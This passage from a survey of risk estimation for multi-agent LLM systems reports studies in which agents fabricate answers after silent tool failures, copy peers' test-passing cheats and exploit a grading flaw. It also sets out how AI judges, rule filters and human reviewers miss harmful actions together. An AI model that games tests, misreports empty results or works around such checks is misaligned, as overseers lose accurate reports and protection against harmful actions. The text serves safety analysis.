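In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) replaced the OR gate with two effects for each message, one for a correct sender and one for a mistaken sender. A message from a mistaken sender can therefore lower the estimated risk if the receiver appears to have caught the error. They tested this on systems of four agents answering mathematical and medical questions. In 46 of 54 comparisons, their method identified wrong final answers better than a method that ignored the senders' messages. Their method needs the receiver's reply, so it cannot warn an agent before it answers.

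The estimates of a network that updates during a run are only as reliable as the signals it receives. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) built such a network for insurance pricing. Four agents prepare the data, build a statistical model, review the work and explain it. Each agent's confidence score comes from the probabilities its language model gave the words it wrote, adjusted using test runs. In one example, most steps had around 80% confidence, but the workflow as a whole had only 55%.

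The researchers then altered the input data in 20 ways, such as by removing values or adding errors. With Llama 2, the network's average confidence stayed at 73%, although the agents detected only 45% of the problems. With Qwen2.5, the agents detected 90% of the problems, but average confidence fell only from 60% to 58%. The scores seem to reflect how fluently the agents wrote more than whether the data were sound.

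This insurance pipeline contains a feedback loop, because the reviewing agent can send work back. Custers and Aslansefat keep their network free of loops by recording only the version that the reviewer finally accepts. This discards the number of attempts, which is useful evidence of whether the accepted work is correct. Suppose an agent always gets 10% of tasks wrong, and makes a mistake on 10% of its attempts at the rest. The reviewer catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects correct work. Work accepted on the first attempt is then wrong about 2% of the time, but work accepted on the fourth attempt is wrong over 90% of the time. Unrolling the loop into separate attempts, as with the coding agent's retries, would preserve this evidence.

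### Tools that fail silently

Some errors start outside the language models, in the tools they use. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that agents can query. In one search for people at companies of a certain size, the job title "vp" returned 28,417 results and "vice_president" returned none. The service reported success both times, so an agent could not tell whether the service had failed to recognize the term or the search had matched nobody.

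The researchers gave such services to twelve language models. Of 94 sessions that ended with an empty result, the models told the user that nothing existed in 41% and invented a figure in 12%. They tried another search term in 12% of the sessions and never found one that worked. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description cut failures on one search field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The researchers are affiliated with the company that provided access to the services, but their findings do not make the vendors it works with look good.

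Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made tools return unusable data to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or invented a reason for withholding the value. The model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and blanked out the value. Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 0.87% when the researchers added one sentence telling the model to declare, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

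Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, found that older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, had a higher rate, presenting empty or broken results as real findings in 56.6% of valid responses. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that partial results also led agents to make up answers, up to 38% of the time, whereas agents that met an outright refusal tended to admit failure. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records".

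A loop-free network can represent all of this if the tool's variable has three states: working, failed with an error message, and failed silently. Suppose a tool fails on 2% of calls and half of those failures are silent. If the agent reports that nothing exists after 41% of silent failures, but never after a failure with an error message, the user gets a false answer on 0.41% of calls. Adding error messages to half of the silent failures would halve that rate, even if the tool still failed as often.

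In the coding agent's pipeline, a silent failure could also get past both safeguards. Before deleting a customer record, the agent might look for open orders and receive an empty list because it misspelled a field name. If the action check and the human reviewer both rely on the agent's report that there are no open orders, both are likely to approve the deletion.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

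*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that copy one another's misconduct. The agents had to write programs, but each program faced one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and allowed agents to report the problem instead. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

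Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors and one agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most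 of the experiments.

Cheating can also start without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the system that graded their work. The exploit spread through a shared library of successful solutions, and later through messages between agents.

Agents that influence one another form a loop, so modeling the spread of cheating requires a dynamic Bayesian network, with one variable per agent per round. Each of Vaid's networks would need 1,280 variables for five rounds. The probability tables could stay small if an agent's behavior depended only on how many of its neighbors had cheated. But the analyst has to know in advance which agents can see which others' work. An analyst who drew arrows only through DeepMind's shared library would have missed the messages.

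Cheating that spreads this way can also undermine a vote. Suppose three agents each cheat 7% of the time. If they work separately, at least two of them cheat on about 1.4% of tasks. If they work in turn and each sees the accepted work of those before it, Vaid's rates of 94% and 4% imply that at least two cheat on about 10% of tasks. The three models in the chemical pipeline read each page without seeing one another's answers, so cheating can't spread between them this way. It could if a company let its voting agents discuss their answers first.

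## Rule filters and AI judges that check an agent's actions

So far, the coding agent's action check has been a hypothetical one that misses 10% of harmful commands. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested real checks on 1,119 actions that an agent with tools might propose. A good check would block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180.

The checks were a rule filter, which compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns, and four AI judges, which are language models that read the same text. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Every check could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", and a "review" answer sends the action to a human. In the figures below, "review" counts as a catch unless strict scoring is specified, in which case it counts as a miss.

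Companies stack such checks because they expect the miss rates to multiply. This worked for one kind of pair and failed for another:

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

If the coding agent proposed a harmful command on 1 task in 1,000 and had no other safeguards, the filter and Opus would let through about 1.3 harmful commands per 100,000 tasks, compared with 5.2 for the two judges.

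Yang reports that the study detected no overlap between the filter's misses and the judges' beyond what chance would produce, but does not claim that they are independent. Seven joint misses are too few to establish that. The result also depends on the mix of actions, which came from three sets. The filter missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in a set about cloud services, databases and software deployment, which its rules were not written for, but only about 6% of those in the other two sets. Opus missed one of the 87. In the largest set, which had 344 harmful actions, the filter and Opus missed six of the same ones, compared with about three expected if they were independent. The pooled figure looks closer to independence because the filter was weakest where Opus was strongest, so a company whose agent rarely touches cloud services may see more overlap.

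Yang also built the filter, tuned it on one of the sets and added rules after it failed on cases in another. On 558 risky shell scripts from a different research team, the filter missed 77% and three judges missed between 60% and 73% under strict scoring. The misses of each filter-judge pair on these scripts were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests, so the results do not apply to someone who knows the filter's patterns and writes a command that matches none of them.

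### How many layers two judges are worth

Yang expresses the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If each of n independent checks misses a share g of harmful actions, all of them miss a share gⁿ. The measure works backwards from the joint miss rate P that the tests found and asks which n would produce it:

gⁿ = P, so n = ln P / ln g

When the checks have different miss rates, g is their geometric mean, which for two checks is the square root of the product. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, so g = 0.1054, and P = 29/560 = 0.0518. Then

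n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 2.96 / 2.25 = 1.32

The second judge adds about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. For the filter and Opus, the geometric mean of their miss rates (g) is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and their joint miss rate (P) is 0.0125, which gives 2.06 layers. This is above 2 because both missed the same action slightly less often than they would have if their misses were independent.

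The lowest possible score is 1 only if the two checks have equal miss rates. Yang also tested a crude 50-pattern blocklist, which missed 86% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it would score at least 1.83 even if it caught nothing that the judge missed. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the minimum for that pair.

Under strict scoring, the six pairs of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the four pairs of the filter with a judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together scored 1.65. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, as GPT-5.5 paired with a judge from DeepSeek scored 1.26.

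According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), two AI components can share training data, a base model, a training procedure, tools and prompts, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a different vendor for one component changes only some of these, because vendors train on much the same public data. A pattern-matching filter uses an entirely different method of checking.

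### What a check adds to the others

When checks are combined, each one helps only by catching harmful actions that the others miss, so its accuracy alone does not predict its value. Haiku missed 10.5% of all harmful actions but 49% (29 of 59) of those that Opus missed. The filter missed 12% (7 of 59) of those that Opus missed. In an event tree where Opus checks each action first, the correct miss rate for the second check is therefore 49% if it is Haiku and 12% if it is the filter.

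Yang measured this for larger stacks by taking each of the four possible groups of three judges and counting the harmful actions that a further check caught after all three had missed them. Added up over the four groups, under strict scoring:

| Added check | Misses alone | Further harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule filter with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
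| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| 50-pattern blocklist | 85.7% | 9 |

The filter and the judges were about equally accurate, but the filter improved the stack four times as much. The extra cloud rules cut the filter's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack, because at least one judge in every group of three already caught each action the rules newly stopped.

The checks also need low miss rates. Even if they fail independently, a filter that misses 53% of the harmful actions in the cloud set lets through roughly half of whatever the other check misses there.

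Overlap between the checks' errors, however, reduces their combined false alarms, because either check can stop an action on its own. The filter and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, with six actions flagged by both. Together they would have stopped 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if their errors were independent.

### When a check passes the decision to a human

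GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than the other checks, and missed another eight outright. If a human catches every harmful action sent for review, its miss rate is 8/560, or 1.4%, the lowest of the four judges. If those actions run without review, the rate rises to 55/560, or 9.8%, which is unremarkable.

Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring rule. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.5 was no longer by far the most accurate judge, and its misses overlapped with other judges' misses about as much as those judges' misses overlapped with one another. As a fourth judge, it caught 13 additional harmful actions instead of 21. The apparent advantage of pairing it with another vendor's model halved. Filter-judge pairs significantly outperformed judge-judge pairs in all 12 comparisons on one set, up from six. Yang calls all five changes reversals,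 though the last two are changes of degree.

Neither scoring rule describes a company whose reviewers catch only some of the harmful actions they receive. A Bayesian network can give the check three states (stops the action, lets it run, sends it to a human), with arrows from the check and the reviewer to the outcome. If reviewers miss 20% of the harmful actions sent to them, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate is (8 + 0.2 × 47) / 560, or 3.1%. Sending reviewers more actions also gives them more work, which may raise their miss rate.

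### A judge that changed without notice

Yang sent the actions to Opus 5 in 112 batches, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name in a response field that many developers would never have looked at.

The substitutions were also uneven, with Opus 4.8 judging 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set but only 32% in the set used to tune the filter. A difference in Opus's results between the two sets could come from the actions or from the model version. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from whichever version answered most of them, but this would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang instead kept all the batches and also analyzed the two versions separately. The filter showed no clear overlap with either version.

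Changing the model version can change a check's miss rate a lot. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6, which Yang later requested by its exact version, missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. But an earlier set of answers, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and only 6 false alarms, so the way Yang presented the actions probably mattered too. The overlap between judges was much more stable than their miss rates. In the later run, pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37 layers under strict scoring.

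If an AI judge runs on a service that can change models without notice, the Bayesian network needs a variable for the model version that actually answered, with an arrow to the variable for whether the judge misses an action it should flag. If two judges rely on the same service, one unannounced change could affect both.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. They calculated the benefit by assuming that programs written independently would fail independently.

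Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually false. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of the input's difficulty. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the joint failure rate is the mean of θ², and by the definition of variance

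mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The independence assumption gives only the first term. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never communicate.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so both would land tails in 25% of tosses if they were independent. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². The extra percentage point is the variance in the probability of tails across the two conditions, 0.1².

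Correlated failures can greatly reduce the benefit of majority voting among reliable programs. In one invented example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs would reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough with independent failures.

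For two different checks, Ghanem replaces the variance with the covariance, which measures whether actions that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. In the invented example of hard-to-recognize commands, hard actions made up 10% of the total and raised both the check's and the reviewer's miss rates by 50 percentage points, so the covariance was 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25%. Adding this to the 2% that independence predicts gives the joint miss rate of 4.25%. The covariance can also be negative, in which case two checks can do better together than independence predicts. This can happen when one filter is weak on cloud commands and its partner is strong on them.

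*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

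About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities shared faults, so shared teaching at one of them does not explain the overlap. Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their original claim to the one problem they studied, and had concluded that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

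*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. In a million trials, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them.

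The excess was smaller than in 1986, but one very unreliable program, with 10,469 failures, raised the number of joint failures expected by chance, so the smaller excess doesn't show that AI programmers are more independent than students. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the excess was 155-fold. Majority votes of three programs still failed less often on average than single programs (131 times per million against 387), partly because the other programs outvoted the unreliable one, which accounted for over half of all failures.

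Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that would be expected if their failures were independent, and under 30% when one model wrote all three. Mixing models therefore helps with code, but most of the improvement expected from independence is still missing.

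Judges may miss the same actions because some actions are hard for any reader to assess or because the judges learned similar habits. More varied training might fix the second cause but not the first. For each pair of judges, Yang tried to separate the two causes by scoring each action's difficulty from the misses of checks outside the pair. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks supplied the score and how Yang counted "review", so the cause remains unclear.

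### Putting the overlap into a network

An analyst who has measured the overlap can enter it in a Bayesian network in two ways. The first is a common-cause variable that makes both judges miss whenever it is present. Call its probability s, and let q be each judge's miss rate when it is absent. For two judges with the same overall miss rate m and joint miss rate P,

m = s + (1 − s) × q

P = s + (1 − s) × q²

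Solving the two equations gives s = (P − m²) / (1 + P − 2m). For Haiku and Opus, s is 4.8% and q is 6.0%. The beta factor, s divided by m, is 46%.

The second way is to add a difficulty variable, as in the coding agent's network. It has three unknowns (the share of hard actions and the miss rates on hard and easy ones), but a test of two equally accurate judges provides only two numbers, m and P. Several networks therefore fit the same test. They disagree about how much a third judge would help, assuming it has the same miss rate and depends on the shared cause in the same way:

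| Network | Each judge's miss rates | Two judges both miss | Three judges all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause present for 4.8% of harmful actions | 100% with the cause, 6.0% without | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 10% of harmful actions are hard | 71% on hard, 3.8% on easy | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| 20% of harmful actions are hard | 51% on hard, 0.5% on easy | 5.2% | 2.6% |

Yang's results are closest to the first row. Of the 29 harmful actions that both Haiku and Opus missed, Sonnet 5 caught only three. This test is imperfect because Sonnet 5 missed 17% of harmful actions by itself. Still, a company that wants to know what a third judge would add should run all three on the same actions instead of extrapolating from two.

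Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, uses the common-cause version to set a limit on what extra checks can prove. Suppose a shared cause is present with probability at most s, and in its absence the checks miss independently, at rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. In the worst case every check misses when the cause is present, so

P(all miss) ≤ s + (1 − s) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Adding checks reduces the product of their miss rates but not s, the share of harmful actions affected by a shared cause of failure. If s is 1% and each check otherwise misses 10% of harmful actions, the bound on the joint miss rate is 1.1% with three checks and just above 1% with six. A company that needs to show a joint miss rate below 0.1% cannot do so by adding more of these checks unless it also reduces s.

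The real joint miss rate may be lower than s, but the company needs evidence of how the checks behave when the cause is present before it can claim a lower figure. If it doesn't know how much the checks' misses overlap, it can claim only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the miss rate of its best check, which is 10.5% for Haiku and Opus.

Some shared causes defeat every check. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a case in software that processed a catalogue of satellites. Two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of constants, so both always gave a status code the same meaning, an overlap the paper calls "total". Someone found the errors by going back to the catalogue's own definitions.

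Small values of s are hard to demonstrate. The filter and all four judges together missed two of Yang's 560 harmful actions, or 0.4%. Even if those actions were a random sample of real ones, this result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.3%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

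The network may also need an arrow from the agent's model to the node for the judge missing a harmful action. A judge built on the same model as the agent may approve the agent's mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring this effect by dividing the judge's miss rate on the agent's own harmful actions by its miss rate on harmful actions from elsewhere. If the judge misses 10% of harmful actions from elsewhere and the ratio is 3, it will miss 30% of the agent's. Yang used prepared actions, so the study does not measure this ratio. Ghanem hypothesizes that builders, defenders and testers based on the same AI fail together.

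### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine methods for making the model itself safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether those methods would fail together. If ten methods each had a 10% chance of failing and failed independently, the chance of all ten failing would be 1 in 10 billion. If their failures coincided perfectly, the chance would still be 1 in 10.

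Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to today's training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Each could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend it shares its developers' goals, if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

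Techniques with fewer shared weaknesses tend to have larger drawbacks. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

In a Bayesian network, each of the seven conditions would be a root variable with arrows to the techniques it can defeat. Dung and Mai provide a first draft of the arrows, based on argument and published research, but no probabilities. The probabilities would be much harder to obtain than Yang's miss rates, which came from counting joint misses over 560 actions. A condition such as early deception would affect a whole model at once, and nobody has a large sample of deceptive models on which to test every technique.

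Dung and Mai see promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, so it does not depend on a human's ability to judge answers. But they also conclude that both techniques could fail if what the model learns in training does not carry over safely to new situations. Adding a third technique with the same weakness would not remove this common cause of failure.

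## Human reviewers who approve an agent's work

Yang's tests of action checks did not measure how often a person would catch the harmful actions that GPT-5.5 sent for review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much human review an AI agent needs before a company can rely on its work. The study also had no human reviewers, but it explicitly assumed a success rate for the reviewer and varied that rate.

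### Sixteen agents and an assumed reviewer

The agents audited hospital records. In one type of case, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the record, applied the clinical standard, answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gave its confidence as a percentage. Sixteen agents each worked through 750 cases and on their own were right about 66% to 76% of the time.

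The oversight policy was a single confidence threshold. The company accepts answers at or above it and sends the rest to a person. If c is the share of cases it accepts, a the agent's success rate on those cases, and h the success rate of human review, then the reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

For each reliability target, Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review while beating the target by five percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability met the target. Adding the five-point margin raised the share of policies that qualified from 46% to 95%.

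Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but needed different amounts of human review. To meet a 76% accuracy target, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6% of cases to a person and GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

The analysis assumes that people get 90% of the reviewed cases right. Chatrath and colleagues repeated it with other accuracy rates, using 31 targets for each of the 16 agents, or 496 policies per rate.

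| Assumed success rate of review | Average share of cases reviewed | Highest target met with the agent doing some of the work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 0.775 |
| 85% | 65.1% | 0.805 |
| 90% | 53.0% | 0.85 or more |
| 100% | 38.9% | 0.85 or more |

Lowering the reviewers' accuracy from 90% to 80% raised the average review load by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies then sent every case to a person. The cap of 0.775 arises mainly because sending more work to reviewers who are right 80% of the time cannot push the system far above 80%. The safety margin also contributes, since a policy with a target of 0.775 had to reach 0.825 on the first half of the cases.

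Reviewers will also find a 90% success rate harder to reach than it sounds, because they receive the agent's weakest answers. The figures for Sonnet 5 at the 76% target imply that it was right on 221 of the 264 cases the company would accept, but on only 61 of the 111 it would send to a person. If reviewers start from the agent's answers, they must fix at least 39 of the 50 wrong ones to reach 90%, even if they leave every correct answer alone.

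Chatrath and colleagues also calculated a break-even rate, the lowest review success rate at which each policy still qualifies. For Sonnet 5 it is 67.7%, which would require reviewers to fix about 14 of the 50 errors. For GPT-5.4 it is 80.5%, or about 36 of 65 errors. A company can test whether its own staff meet the break-even rate, which makes it more useful than the 90% figure.

Their formula allows the success rate of review to change with the threshold, but their calculations keep it constant. Suppose reviewers see 30% of cases and get 90% of those right, and the agent gets 84% of the rest right. The system's reliability is 85.8%. If the company doubles the share it reviews to 60%, the agent might get 88% of its remaining, easier cases right. But if the extra work lowers the reviewers' success rate to 80%, reliability falls to 83.2%.

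### How engineers estimate human error

Nuclear engineers also lacked measurements of human performance decades earlier, so they developed human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating how often people will fail at a task. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, draft 1980, final version 1983) describes one of the most widely used methods. The analyst divides a job into steps, arranges them in an event tree and gives each step an error probability. They then adjust the probabilities for working conditions, such as stress or poor instructions, and for dependence between steps.

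Dependence here means that one failure makes the next more likely. If N is the error rate of a reviewer acting alone, the 1983 handbook gives these error rates for the same reviewer after an earlier failure, such as a first reviewer's miss:

| Dependence on the earlier failure | Formula | If N = 0.1 | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
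| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has the form d + (1 − d) × N, where d is the degree of dependence: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. With probability d, the second person fails for the same reason as the first, and otherwise fails at the usual rate, N. Dependence limits how much a very careful reviewer can help, as the last column shows. Even with low dependence (d = 1/20), a second reviewer can reduce misses at most 20-fold, however rarely that reviewer errs alone.

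The three intermediate values of d have no documented basis, according to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park rearrange the formula to estimate d from counts. If the first person fails in w trials and both people fail in m of those, then

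d = (m − w × N) / (w × (1 − N))

Yang and Park tried this on pairs of actions by the same student, using students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. In eight example pairs, d ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and they took N from another method instead of measuring it, so the range mostly shows that such small samples can establish little.

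The formula works equally well for software. For the harmful actions that Opus and Haiku both missed in Yang's tests, it gives d = 43%, close to the handbook's value for high dependence.

### Predictions for simulator crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, whose overall results the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2014, tested whether methods of this kind predict what people do. Fourteen licensed crews faced simulated emergencies at a research center in Halden, Norway, without knowing in advance what would happen. Thirteen teams of analysts, using a variety of methods, predicted how often crews would fail at each of a series of actions without knowing how the crews had performed.

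Small changes in what the crews could see greatly affected their performance. In one scenario, a steam generator tube ruptured, and the crew had to identify the leaking generator and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the standard version, but only 7 did when the radiation indicators that normally point to the leak also failed.

The analysts' estimates for the same action typically spanned a factor of about 100 for the tube ruptures and about 10 for a second type of emergency, a loss of feedwater, even after excluding the highest and lowest estimate for each action. Some analyses gave low error rates for the hardest actions, where several crews failed. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a user could not correct them by a fixed factor. Overall, the analyses ranked the actions by difficulty better than they estimated error rates, although individual methods often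 produced different rankings.

The loss-of-feedwater scenario also tested the handbook's treatment of dependence. The crews had to start emergency cooling before the steam generators dried out, but two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Seven of the ten crews analyzed failed to start it in time. Many were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the feedwater and did not question the levels. Only one of the three successful crews had noticed the problem. The other two started the cooling for an unrelated reason, so counting successes alone would overstate how many crews noticed it.

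Most analysts applied the handbook's dependence model to the crews that had failed and predicted that they would often fail again to start the cooling before the core was damaged, but all seven crews succeeded. Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the probability of seven successes would have been at most 1 in 128. It would have been about 70% under low dependence and about 34% under moderate dependence. The result therefore makes high dependence implausible here, but seven crews are too few to choose among the lower levels.

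The NRC report attributes the error to the usual way of judging dependence, which looks at fixed features such as whether the same crew uses the same procedure. By the second decision, the crews had new information. A newer NRC model therefore accounts for how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. For the coding agent, this is a reason to give a second reviewer something the first did not have, such as the result of running the command on a copy of the database, since the same line of text alone gives the second reviewer no new chance to notice what is wrong.

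### Approval rates and miss rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

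A reviewer's approval rate does not measure how many harmful commands they miss. Suppose 1 in 1,000 commands is harmful. One reviewer rejects every harmful command, along with 2.9% of the harmless ones because they are clumsy or unnecessary. Another rejects 3% of commands at random without reading any. Both approve about 97% of all commands, but the second reviewer also approves about 97% of the harmful ones.

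*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks make testable claims about how much freedom each agent has, and that such a claim should fail if approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". Logs can show that somebody approved 50 commands in a minute, but nobody can use them to tell the two reviewers above apart without also knowing which commands were harmful.

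Anthropic measured the miss rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an AI check that replaces most permission prompts. Its published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

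| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode missed 11%. Adding a tester to auto mode would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognize. With these counts, Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of 62%, but this is a rough estimate because the testers rejected only six of the commands that auto mode missed.

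With these miss rates, the coding agent from the earlier examples would make about 10.5 harmful changes per 100,000 tasks, five times the original figure of 2.1. If the human reviewer were its only safeguard, it would make about 86. Process engineers' usual assumption that a person fails to act on one alarm in ten would be badly wrong here. An alarm signals that something is unusual, but a permission prompt looks the same whether or not the command is harmful.

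This result calls for some caution. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live database, but they knew they were being watched, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review such changes far more carefully than the testers did, and the study did not test whether they do.

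Fatigue explains only part of why reviewers miss dangerous commands. Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Limiting each reviewer to a few prompts might therefore triple the catch rate, but even the fresh testers missed about 83%.

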